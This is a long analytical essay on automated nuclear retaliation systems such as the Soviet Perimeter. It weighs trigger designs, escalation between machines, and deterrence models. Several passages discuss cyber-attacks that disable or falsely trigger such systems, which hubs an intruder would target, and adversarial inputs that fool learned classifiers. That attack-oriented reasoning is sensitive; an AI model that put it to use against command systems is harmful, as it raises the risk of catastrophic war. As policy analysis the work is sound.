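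Suppose a terrorist group explodes a single nuclear bomb in a capital city and kills the country's leaders. A machine that checks for a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leaders would correctly detect both. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly used sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure, none of which can show who set off a bomb. A machine relying on them would fire at whichever enemy its owner had chosen in advance, even if that country was not involved. A third country's weapon or an accident could have the same effect. An accident seems the least likely cause, since Lowther and McGiffin count about three dozen involving American nuclear weapons since 1950, and none led to a nuclear explosion.

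Automatic retaliation could also respond badly to a limited strike. An enemy that is losing a conventional war might destroy one remote airfield with a small nuclear weapon, hoping to frighten its opponent into a ceasefire. Horowitz and colleagues see this logic in Russian thinking. The government under attack might want to answer in kind, use conventional weapons or negotiate. A fixed rule would either do nothing or launch a reply planned for a different attack.

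Advocates can rightly answer much of this by pointing out that an automatic system does not have to be the only way of retaliating. While leaders are alive and in contact, they can respond to any number of explosions however they like, so a high threshold does not let an enemy set off a few bombs without risking retaliation. But if a small strike kills the leaders, no threshold avoids both failing to retaliate against an enemy and retaliating after a terrorist attack. An enemy could destroy the leadership with three explosions and stop there if the machine requires ten, while a threshold of one would let a single terrorist bomb set it off.

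The line is even harder to draw if non-nuclear attacks can set the system off. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that if an attack puts its nuclear command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The essay takes this as a sign of possible interest in full automation, though it could also describe a standing order to human officers. The statement does not specify how much danger would trigger a launch. South Korea plans for conventional attacks on the North's nuclear forces, and a missile aimed at an ordinary command bunker might meet the condition without anyone in Seoul realising it.

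Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of essays, warns that an enemy could mistake an attack on conventional capabilities for an attack on nuclear ones, especially early in a war. It also considers an attacker who expects the other side to hesitate to use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack, even one that badly damages its nuclear forces. If a machine controlled retaliation, such an attacker could disable one satellite or relay station at a time. The attacker could stop just short of the machine's threshold for retaliating if its owner had published it, but might cross it by mistake if the owner had kept it secret.

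A system triggered by warning of a missile attack could also answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, because some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. This could happen even if satellites detected the launch correctly and radars tracked the flight path accurately. A system triggered by a nuclear detonation avoids that mistake. But a missile's track usually shows where it came from, so a warning-triggered system is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country.

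### Ending a war that has already started

Two governments that have begun a limited nuclear war may both want to stop. To do that, each has to show that it could keep fighting but would prefer not to. Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that machines would probably interpret such signals less reliably than people do. Software that pursues fixed goals might misinterpret an enemy who is showing resolve while also looking for a way out. If the enemy relied on software too, each machine would also have to interpret the other's behaviour.

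Two countries might each use a few nuclear weapons and then agree by telephone to stop. An hour later, a submarine that has not heard about the ceasefire could fire another missile. The president of the country that fired it could call to explain, and the other president could decide not to retaliate. An automatic system that launches on warning would treat the missile as an attack and retaliate.

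A detonation-triggered system has a different weakness in this situation. Explosions have already happened, so the only remaining condition for retaliation is lost contact with the leaders. Nuclear war destroys antennas and relay stations, so the system could correctly detect that it had lost contact while the leaders were alive in a bunker and negotiating with the enemy.

O'Brien cites Kahn's comparison of controlling escalation to dead reckoning, in which a navigator without landmarks estimates his position from speed and compass direction. Leaders would have to work from what they knew before the war and whatever reports still got through. O'Brien doubts that software would cope better than people with missing and misleading data. Advocates of AI command systems have cited AI's success at the board game Go, but he points out that both Go players can see every stone.

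Slow weapons show how a commitment that nobody can revoke might interfere with negotiations. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Russia's Poseidon torpedo, at its reported top speed, would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. If Moscow could not recall it, Russian diplomats might spend that time seeking a ceasefire while a nuclear strike was on its way.

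An owner could reduce the problem by programming the system to accept a ceasefire signal, or by switching it off when talks begin. Perimeter reportedly allowed between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. These precautions work only if somebody thought of them before the war and the signal gets through. Human arrangements have similar limits, since a British submarine commander acting on a letter of last resort cannot negotiate. But he might pick up a broadcast, realise that the fighting had stopped, and delay launching.

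### Attacking before the system is on

A rival that knows an automatic system is coming may prefer to attack before it is ready. In the earlier model, striking a state without such a system had an expected value of −50, and striking a state with one had a value of −85. A rival that expects to lose 40 by waiting will therefore hold back. Suppose it then learns that the system will be ready in six months, and expects to lose 60 by living with it, perhaps because the owner will push harder in every dispute. The rival now does better to attack before the system is ready, when it expects to lose 50, even though the finished system would deter it by raising the expected loss from an attack to 85.

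This could only happen with a rival that was already close to war and expected harm from a system that is supposed to fire only in retaliation. A government with no plans to attack has little to fear from more certain retaliation, and trying to prevent it would carry a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The Soviet Union seems to have built Perimeter without provoking anyone, but it did not tell the Americans. An owner who wants to deter an enemy has to make the system known, so the Soviet experience is a poor guide to what would happen after an announcement.

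Automating retaliation is also dangerous if the opponent does not know about it. Horowitz and colleagues adapt Kahn's example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. A state that automates retaliation but cannot prove that it has done so is like a driver who tears out the wheel but keeps it in the car, so that he can no longer turn and the other driver does not know it.

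Switching the system on during a crisis is probably more dangerous than building it in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin hope that announcing the switch would encourage restraint, but an enemy might see it as preparation for an attack. Schelling describes this problem in the Europe of 1914 in a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted on the blog Isegoria (2026). Countries prepared for war by calling up reserves and moving them by rail, but these were also the steps by which they started one, and stopping halfway was hard and dangerous.

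Nuclear forces can cause the same confusion. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to launch under attack might look much like one preparing to strike first. A warning-triggered system needs missiles that can leave within minutes, and its owner would probably also move leaders to shelters and send more submarines to sea. The enemy would see all this at about the time it heard the announcement. A government planning a first strike might make the same announcement to discourage its victim from retaliating.

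A detonation-triggered system is less alarming because its missiles do not need to launch so quickly. The owner could also leave it on permanently, so nobody would have to turn it on at the start of a crisis. But then a terrorist bomb could trigger it even when there was no crisis.

### Two automatic systems facing each other

If both sides automate retaliation, each system's response may cause the other to fire, even if neither is faulty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) warns that two AI command systems could push each other to extremes, and compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped make share prices plunge within minutes.

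In this invented example, countries A and B are fighting a conventional war at sea. Both have switched on warning-triggered systems that act on satellite data. Each system takes two minutes to match an attack to a scenario and order the reply that its country's president chose in peacetime. Land-based missiles launch two minutes after the order and take 30 minutes to arrive.

| Minute | What happens |
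|---|---|
| 0 | A submarine from A fires four conventional missiles at a radar in B that helps to direct attacks on A's ships. The radar also provides nuclear warning. |
| 1 | B's satellites detect the four launches. |
| 3 | B's machine finds the closest scenario, a limited strike on the nuclear command system, and orders ten nuclear missiles fired at A's missile bases. |
| 5 | B's ten missiles leave their silos. |
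| 6 | A's satellites detect them. |
| 8 | A's machine classifies this as an attack on its nuclear forces and orders 200 missiles fired. |
| 10 | A's 200 missiles leave their silos. |
| 11 | B's satellites detect them. |
| 13 | B's machine orders the launch of all its remaining land-based missiles. |
| 15 | A's conventional missiles destroy the radar. B's remaining missiles leave their silos. |
| 35 | The first nuclear warheads reach A. |
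| 40 | A's warheads reach B. |

The sensors are accurate throughout, and both machines follow their instructions. A's president has four minutes from when B's missiles are detected to when his own launch. Even if he can cancel the launch, he has to learn what has happened, work out that his own attack on the radar caused it, and decide to leave ten nuclear missiles unanswered for the moment. People who have the chance to override a machine may not take it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

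But the speed in this example comes mostly from how the owners set up the machines. With a flight time of 30 minutes, a machine could detect a launch at minute 1 and wait until minute 28 before ordering a reply, and the missiles would still get away in time. If B's machine had waited 15 minutes, its operators would have seen that the attack on the radar was conventional. The Modern War Institute essay recommends buffers and other ways of gaining time for this reason. Share trading has no similar delay between a decision and its effect, so the flash crash is a weaker comparison than it first appears.

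The delay is harder to keep if an enemy has faster weapons, such as the hypersonic cruise missiles that worry Lowther and McGiffin. If a missile with a six-minute flight time were detected at minute 1, a machine would have to order the launch by minute 4, leaving three minutes for any human to object. Faster weapons therefore make automation more attractive, but they also make it more dangerous for both sides to automate retaliation.

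In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (Rethink Priorities, 2023), Oliver Guest doubts that a clash between autonomous conventional weapons would escalate rapidly to nuclear forces. Those weapons are likely to fight where communications are poor, which would slow escalation. He also notes that nuclear powers have fought each other before without using nuclear weapons. His first point applies less to the example, because the satellites detect missile launches directly and do not need reports from the battlefield.

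Detonation triggers would stop the chain of events at its first step. B's machine would do nothing when the conventional missiles hit the radar, because it would detect no nuclear explosion. Two such systems could still retaliate against each other in a nuclear war, but each would launch only after warheads had landed and contact with its leaders had failed. The rapid exchange in the table therefore requires warning triggers.

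### What a protected state might dare to do

A government that is sure of its own retaliation may take more risks below the nuclear level. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight smaller ones, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers this as one interpretation of the war in Ukraine, in which Russia attacked and Western governments supplied Ukraine with advanced weapons, while both sides avoided nuclear escalation. Johnson adds that leaders who trust AI too much to predict an enemy's reactions may attempt provocations they would otherwise think too risky.

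Submarines that an enemy cannot find also produce this boldness, and the United States has had them for decades. An automatic system would mainly change the behaviour of a government that now holds back because it fears decapitation. Such a government's deterrent would also improve most, so it is difficult to protect it without freeing it to act more boldly.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe a more direct use of automation for aggression. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and announces that a machine will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. The same threat from a human leader is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that making such threats, and deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war, may be rational even when using the weapons would not be, because an aggressor might get what it wanted without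 firing. Survey evidence suggests that automation could make such threats somewhat more effective.

A machine triggered by nuclear explosions or incoming missiles would not serve this purpose, because NATO troops arriving in Estonia would cause no nuclear explosion and might fire no missiles towards Russia. Russia would need a machine that reacted to conventional intervention, like Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine with its list of forbidden acts. It would then have to define intervention precisely enough for software. A few hundred soldiers might count, but whether a surveillance drone or a shipment of ammunition should is less obvious. If NATO intervened anyway, the machine would start a nuclear war that Russia had strong reasons to avoid. NATO would know that bluffing was safer for Russia than using such a machine, so it might not believe the threat.

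### How assured retaliation could buy time

Automatic retaliation might also prevent a war by removing a leader's reason to fire early. Suppose a president receives an ambiguous warning of an attack. If waiting might leave nobody able to retaliate, he has to choose between launching on what may be a false alarm and perhaps never launching. If he is confident that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether warheads land.

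A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the chance that the warning is real, *C* the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake, *V* the loss the president attaches to leaving a real attack unanswered, and *r* the chance that retaliation will still happen if he waits. Assume that an early launch always gets through. Firing early then looks better only if

(1 − *q*) × *C* < *q* × (1 − *r*) × *V*.

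If *C* and *V* are equal and *r* is 0.60, the president will fire once he is more than about 71 per cent sure that the attack is real. If an automatic system raises *r* to 0.95, he will hold back until he is more than 95 per cent sure, even though the attacker's arsenal and the evidence are the same.

Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to ease the pressure on Soviet leaders to use their weapons or lose them. That would also explain why the Soviets kept the system secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten Washington. Rethink Priorities similarly describes it as a safety measure that spared leaders from relying on doubtful warnings or deciding very quickly. An enemy that learns of such a system has less reason to fear a hasty launch and less to gain from killing the leaders. Lowther and McGiffin say that after the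 United States found out about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly.

This is a serious argument for a machine that waits for detonations, but not for one that fires on warning, because that machine would make the early launch the president was supposed to be able to avoid. Lowther and McGiffin credit Perimeter with allowing Soviet leaders to ride out a first strike and write that an American dead hand "would serve a similar purpose". But their automatic mode responds to inbound weapons, so it would launch before the first strike landed.

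Even with a detonation trigger, a president may still feel pressure to launch if most of his missiles are in silos, because waiting could mean losing them. The Soviet system was also not fully automated, since people in a bunker reportedly made the final decision. Reliable predelegation to officers who could survive an attack might have given leaders the same time without a machine. Survivable weapons also help. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights started flashing. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend strengthening second-strike forces, partly because a state that trusts them has less reason to automate. A machine would add most where an attack could kill the people who would order a launch but leave the weapons usable.

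## Why the case depends on security against cyber-attack

Both the case for automatic retaliation and the objections covered so far assume that the system would do what its owner told it to. An enemy has good reason to prevent that. A disabling attack is a cyber-attack that stops the system from firing when it should, and a triggering attack is one that makes it fire when it should not. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, warn against considering any computer system perfectly secure. Security measures can only make an attack too expensive or risky to be practical.

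Protecting the system against attacks that prevent retaliation can make it easier to trick into firing, and the reverse is also true. If its owner programs it to treat a loss of sensor data as a sign of war, a broken link brings it closer to firing, but if it is programmed to wait, an enemy may be able to keep it waiting. O'Brien sees the same difficulty, arguing that a system able to tolerate lost data may solve the original problem no better than the people it replaces.

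A country planning a nuclear strike would want to disable its victim's retaliatory system. It would have little reason to trigger the system, since the missiles would land on its own territory. But a third party might trigger it to start a war between two other countries, hoping to stay out of the war. An intruder who was only spying might also set the system off by mistake.

A third party would need the victim to blame the wrong country. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence about who attacked, or whether anyone did. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any incident and suspects the others less, so the others attack more too. An attacker who can pose as another country will tend to choose one that is already aggressive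 and whose attacks are easy to identify. If a retaliation system is built with one main enemy in mind, a third party can therefore work out which country to imitate.

The same model gives automation some support, because a defender who can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation faces fewer attacks from everyone. But the best policy may be to retaliate less after very ambiguous evidence, since once attackers are deterred, more of the ambiguous signals will be false alarms. Baliga and colleagues also find that deterrence improves if a defender detects nothing in cases where it would otherwise have blamed the wrong country. They had ordinary cyber-attacks in mind, but a mistake with nuclear weapons would do far more harm, so there is even more reason to build a machine that holds fire when it cannot tell who attacked.

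### What a person adds

In a human-run system, false data has to get past both the equipment and a person who can ask whether it makes sense. That person may know that a certain radar has been faulty all week, or could call someone at the place supposedly under attack.

Jacquelyn Schneider, now a political scientist at Stanford, was a young watch officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, monitoring a display for signs of a North Korean attack. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a *Texas National Security Review* podcast interview, she says that the first time an officer in that job sees a track heading south, it looks like war. A more experienced colleague would explain that only a few sensors were working at that time of day, and that they tended to malfunction in known ways. She could then disbelieve that track and still trust the rest of the display.

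Suppose an intruder's false data deceives the warning software one time in 100, and an officer wrongly accepts the resulting warning one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 leads to a launch. If the software both judges the evidence and fires, with no officer involved, one attempt in 100 leads to a launch. The officer adds much less protection if the only evidence is the software's verdict, because whatever deceived the software will probably deceive the officer too. A useful human check therefore needs separate evidence and time to examine it. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that careful checking may use up the minutes that faster software was supposed to save.

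People also seem reluctant to start a nuclear war on doubtful evidence. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, writes that they have so far been "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms, especially those caused by cyber vulnerabilities. This caution is a defence against cyber-attacks meant to trigger a launch, though an advocate of automation could object that an enemy might exploit it in a real attack. A machine would have only as much of this caution as its engineers had managed to specify.

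### When hacking cancels the deterrent

The earlier model can show how secure an automatic system has to be. In that model, the frightened state would strike if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 0.70, and automation raised that chance from 0.60 to 0.95.

Now let *h* be the chance, as the attacker sees it, that it can disable the system. Retaliation has a probability of 0.95 if the system works and 0.30 if it does not. The second figure is lower than the original 0.60 because officers may have come to rely on the machine, and because an intruder who can reach it may be able to reach other parts of the command system. The overall chance of retaliation is then

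*r* = 0.95 × (1 − *h*) + 0.30 × *h* = 0.95 − 0.65*h*.

All these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of disabling the system (*h*) | Chance of retaliation (*r*) | What the frightened state does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Waits |
| 0.20 | 0.82 | Waits |
| 0.38 | 0.70 | Is almost indifferent |
| 0.54 | 0.60 | Strikes, as it would have done without the machine |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | Strikes, with less to fear than if there were no machine |

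Deterrence fails once *h* passes about 0.38. The owner can raise that limit by maintaining the older, human arrangements. If the probability of retaliation after a disabling attack is still 0.60, the frightened state strikes only once *h* passes about 0.71. The calm state strikes only if the probability of retaliation is below 0.10, so it would not strike even if it were certain to disable the machine. Hacking therefore affects deterrence mainly in a crisis, as does automation itself.

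It also matters whether the attacker can check before striking that its cyber-attack has worked. If *h* is 0.20 and the attacker cannot check, it faces a 0.82 chance of retaliation and waits. If it can check, it will strike in the one case in five where it knows the system is down, because the chance of retaliation is then only 0.30. An attacker may therefore be more dangerous when it is confident than when it is unsure. In Schneider's war games, uncertainty about cyber-weapons made players slower and more restrained, while having cyber capabilities of their own often made them more confident. She told the Texas National Security Review that she had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war.

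### The break-even rule

Deterring more attacks is not enough to justify the system if it also starts wars by mistake. Automation pays only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than it adds in false launches, from hacking and error together. If *A*₀ is the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without the system, *A*₁ the chance with it, *E* the added chance of a false launch through error and *T* the added chance through a triggering attack, the rule is

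*A*₀ − *A*₁ > *E* + *T*.

This treats every nuclear war as equally bad, however it starts. *T* includes the risk from triggering attacks. *A*₁ includes the effect of a possible disabling attack, because an enemy who thinks it can switch the system off is more likely to strike. The following figures are invented.

| Yearly chance | Ordinary year | Year of severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack without the system | 0.10% | 5.0% |
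| Deliberate attack with the system | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| False launches added by error | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| False launches added by hacking | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Net change in the chance of war | Up 0.03 points | Down 1.8 points |

In the ordinary year, the risk of deliberate attack is so low that even rare false launches outweigh the system's benefit. In the crisis year, the system is worth having only while the enemy doubts that it can disable the system. If the enemy becomes confident enough that the chance of a deliberate attack with the system in place rises from 2 to 4.5 per cent, the system removes half a percentage point of risk but adds 1.2 points.

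These results seem to favour the Lowther–McGiffin plan to switch to automatic mode only in a crisis. But a third party who wanted a war would have most to gain from a triggering attack then, since both governments would already be expecting the worst.

A system that might fire by mistake also gives its enemy less reason to hold back. Suppose the frightened state sees a 5 per cent chance that it will lose 90 to a false launch even if it does nothing. Its expected loss from waiting then rises from 60 to about 64.5, and it will strike if it puts the chance of retaliation below about 0.75. The highest value of *h* at which the system still deters falls from 0.38 to about 0.32. An owner who leaves the system open to triggering attacks therefore needs even better protection against disabling ones.

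Nobody could confirm from experience that a real system met the rule. At the ordinary year's risk of attack, even a perfect deterrent could prevent at most one attack per 1,000 years, so the system would have to cause fewer false launches than that. Yet fifty years without a false launch would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a nearly 6 per cent chance of one each year. Past reliability is also a poorer guide to hackers than to faulty parts, because hackers learn and choose when to act.

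### Secret exploits

Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, offers a more reassuring calculation. Two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and each can stand firm or submit. If both stand firm, there is a nuclear war, unless a cyber-attack stops one side's missiles from launching. A modest chance of stopping the enemy's launch does not change which outcomes are stable. Above a certain threshold, however, a state does best to stand firm whatever its enemy does, and an enemy without a similar capability has to submit. The threshold is

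*p*\* = (*s* − *d*) / [(*s* − *d*) + (*w* − *c*)],

where *s* − *d* is how much better it is to submit than to have a nuclear war, and *w* − *c* is how much better it is to win than to compromise. If those differences are 90 and 10, the threshold is 0.90. Soper expects it to be close to 1 in a real nuclear crisis, so that only an extremely reliable cyber capability would matter.

This limit is much higher than 0.38 because Soper's states can avoid war by submitting and lose only a modest amount, whereas the frightened state expects to lose 60 by waiting. A government is unlikely to risk its survival on malicious software if it can safely back down, but it might if it thinks war is coming anyway.

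Soper's basic version also assumes that each side knows what the other can do. The weaker state submits because it knows that its launch would probably fail. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) worry about what happens when it does not know this. They argue that nuclear weapons deter partly because both sides can see them. Knowing about an enemy's missile does little to reduce the damage it can do, but a victim who learns of an exploit, a way of using a flaw in a computer system, may be able to repair the flaw.

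An attacker who has found a way to disable a retaliation system cannot use that method as a threat without risking its loss. If the attacker keeps the method secret, the owner continues to rely on a deterrent that may no longer work. In a crisis, the attacker stands firm because it knows about the exploit, while the owner still trusts the system and stands firm too. If the owner announces that it has switched the system to automatic mode, it may expect the attacker to back down and take greater risks, even though the attacker knows the threat is empty.

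Gartzke and Lindsay describe what could happen in a crisis, depending on whether an attacker has actually broken into the system and what the owner notices. Their categories are summarised here.

| What the owner notices | No real intrusion | A real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War, because the two sides judge the balance of power differently |
| A problem it cannot fix | The enemy can bluff, or the owner may fire early | The enemy can coerce, or the owner may fire early |
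| A problem it believes it has fixed | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

If the owner of an automatic system notices an intrusion, it must either switch the system off and lose the protection in the middle of a crisis, or leave it on and risk the intruder triggering it. The owner may not know whether the intruder means to spy or to sabotage, since spies and saboteurs use many of the same methods to get in.

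An attacker does not always have to keep its exploit secret. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that some intrusions may take so long to repair that an attacker could reveal one and demand concessions before losing its advantage. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state can sometimes gain by revealing secret capabilities, depending partly on how unusual they are. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recommend hiding a capability that is hard to replace and easy to counter, which would usually describe a way of disabling a nuclear retaliation system. Green and Long cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command, including that of nuclear forces. The account comes from East German intelligence. Washington apparently kept quiet because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

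### Showing the system to an enemy

The owner of an automatic retaliation system faces a similar problem. Showing enough of the system to make it believable would also help an enemy defeat it, whereas the Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square without making them much less dangerous.

In the model, disclosure might backfire. Suppose the frightened state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine exists, and a 20 per cent chance that it could disable the machine if it does. It then puts the chance of retaliation at 71 per cent, which is just enough to deter it. The owner then gives a convincing demonstration. The state is now certain that the machine exists, but it has also learned enough to raise its chance of disabling the machine to 45 per cent. The chance of retaliation falls to about 66 per cent, so the state strikes.

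The owner might avoid this by revealing what the system can do without revealing how. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Even noisy signals about a defender's ability to retaliate can deter an attacker in some cases, according to the model of cyber-deterrence in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022).

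Partial disclosure works better for showing that a command system can survive an attack than for showing that it is automatic, since an exercise cannot prove that no human sent the order. This helps a government that relies on people, which can show its spare command posts and communication links without having to prove that a machine acts independently.

### Central hubs and false data

How much damage an intruder can do depends partly on how the system's parts are connected. Schneider compares nuclear command networks using percolation theory, which studies how many parts a network can lose before it stops working. The internet can lose many nodes at random and keep working because it has a huge number of small nodes and many routes between them. A network with a few large hubs and few routes may fail after losing one or two hubs. Nuclear states use hubs because they are efficient and make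 it easier to control who can give an order.

Her argument combines this with entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces.

| | A few large hubs with few routes | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems share equipment | Highest risk of inadvertent escalation | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems are separate | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

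Separate systems with a few hubs carry the highest risk of deliberate use because the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect a large effect. If the hubs are shared, a conventional attack could threaten nuclear forces by mistake. In a large, shared network, no single loss is likely to be disastrous, but operators may not understand how a fault in one part affects another.

These hypotheses are drawn from theory. Schneider notes in the interview that nobody has yet seen a cyber-attack produce nuclear effects, so there are no cases to test them on. If they are right, the proposal for automatic retaliation has a weakness, because a single machine that receives the warning data and sends the launch orders would be the kind of hub that makes an attacker confident. American warning sensors have become more numerous and varied, which makes them hard to blind, but their data increasingly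 comes together in a few processing centres. Command posts are fewer still, and Schneider considers them the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose.

Entanglement can also weaken security in peacetime. Avin and Amadae warn that shared satellites, intelligence systems and logistics networks often receive less security scrutiny because people don't think of them as nuclear.

Schneider considers false data more dangerous than lost data. When a data feed goes dead, operators know something is wrong and can turn to a backup. But they may act on false data before they suspect anything, and if they later discover the deception, they may stop trusting true warnings as well. She also thinks attackers are more likely to succeed in falsifying data than in knocking out a central hub.

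Having many sensors gives some protection, because software can compare their reports and discard the ones that do not fit. The protection is weaker if the false data enters at the hub where the reports are combined. Schneider doubts that a watch officer today could discount a single faulty source, as her colleague did. With so many sensors feeding one picture, she says, she would have to believe all of it or none of it. Engineers can write a rule for how an automatic system handles missing data, such as calling a human, but they cannot write a similar rule for false data that the system has accepted as true.

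### Why learned systems add weaknesses

A computer that follows a simple fixed rule is relatively easy to protect, because its owner can limit its inputs and keep it off other networks. Avin and Amadae explain that these precautions conflict with what people want from more autonomous systems, which need many inputs and a wide range of functions. Each additional connection gives an intruder another possible way in.

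Nobody can read a neural network like a written rule, so engineers have to rely on testing, and they may run a million tests without finding the input that makes it fail. Tamburrini cites image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and a model turtle for a rifle after researchers made changes a person would hardly notice. Avin and Amadae reported in 2019 that nobody had found a robust solution to deliberately misleading inputs, despite several years of heavy research.

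High accuracy in ordinary tests does not show that a classifier is secure against attack. A classifier that is right 99.99 per cent of the time on a fair sample of sensor data still gets some inputs wrong. An attacker can search for those inputs and needs only one that works. Tamburrini adds that a nuclear decision-maker would need to understand why the system had produced its result in order to catch an error that a person would find obvious. If the system launches without human approval, an explanation can only help investigators afterwards.

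Warning software that advises people also has these weaknesses, but an automatic system would turn a wrong classification into a launch order. An owner could reduce the danger by using learned software only to sort evidence and leaving the trigger to a simple rule based on physical events such as nuclear explosions. The owner would then give up the ability to fire on warning.

### How far better security could help

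Breaking into a nuclear command system is much harder than breaking into an office network. Lindsay (2019) thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate such systems, but says the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Schneider likewise expects attacks on central command posts to be the least likely to succeed. An attacker would have to get in, remain unnoticed, and produce the right effect at the moment of a nuclear strike, with its own survival at stake. These difficulties are good evidence that *h* may be low for a well-defended system. They are less reassuring about triggering attacks, because an attacker who wants a war between two other countries can fail many times and does not need to succeed on a particular day.

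Redundancy can protect against both blocked retaliation and a launch triggered by an attacker. If there are three separate retaliation systems, an attacker might have a 10 per cent chance of controlling each. If any one system can fire alone, the attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking retaliation but about a 27 per cent chance of triggering a launch. If all three must agree, those figures are reversed. If two of the three must agree, each chance is below 3 per cent. These figures assume that the systems fail independently. If all three use the same software, one flaw may defeat them all, and the chance returns to 10 per cent. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore recommend varied components and several communication routes.

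AI can help defenders too. It can search an owner's software for flaws before an enemy finds them, watch networks for unusual activity, and maintain warning of an attack when some sensors fail. The owner has an advantage in finding flaws because it can examine its own code, which an outsider may never see. But Avin and Amadae expect AI to make attacks cheaper, faster and harder to trace. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and a government may be slow to change software on which its nuclear forces depend, since every change has to be tested separately.

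Advocates can also point out that human-run command is open to hacking. A president relies on the same satellites, displays and communication links, so false data could persuade him to launch and a broken link could stop his order. The break-even rule therefore counts only the false launches that automation adds. Replacing a government's officers with a machine might add very little risk if they would act on whatever the screen shows, but it would add much more if they have independent evidence and are willing to doubt a warning.

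The balance is likely to be worst for the countries that might want automation most. A state with few nuclear weapons and a fragile command system has the most reason to fear decapitation. Gartzke and Lindsay expect such a state to be easier to hack than the United States, and they consider a crisis between a strong cyber power and a weak one the most dangerous. If the state built an automatic system to make up for its weakness, it could give its stronger enemy a single target to disable.

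## What nuclear-armed states have built and what they have pledged

As far as outsiders know, the Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic retaliation system, with Perimeter. The United States and Britain also feared an attack that would wipe out their leadership, but they dealt with that risk mainly by delegating authority to people. Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep humans in control of the launch decision, though they have started to use AI in the work that leads up to it.

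### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had reason to think that the United States might try to kill them first. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that President Jimmy Carter signed a secret directive in 1980 targeting the Soviet leadership. American officials then leaked that part so that Moscow would notice. At the end of 1983 the United States began to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin feared that they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

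The American analyst Bruce Blair revealed Perimeter to the public in a *New York Times* article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, added details from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had helped to finish it. Together with Hoffman's account, they give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. The General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio bunker outside Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Blair calls this a "fail deadly" message, because the bunker can then act without further orders.
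2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they register any, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If a link still works, and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without more signs of attack, it assumes that somebody is alive to give the order and shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground.
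5. The launch order goes out through a buried antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away. These take off and spend about 30 minutes broadcasting the order to the nuclear missiles that have survived. In Blair's account, those missiles then fire without any help from their own crews.

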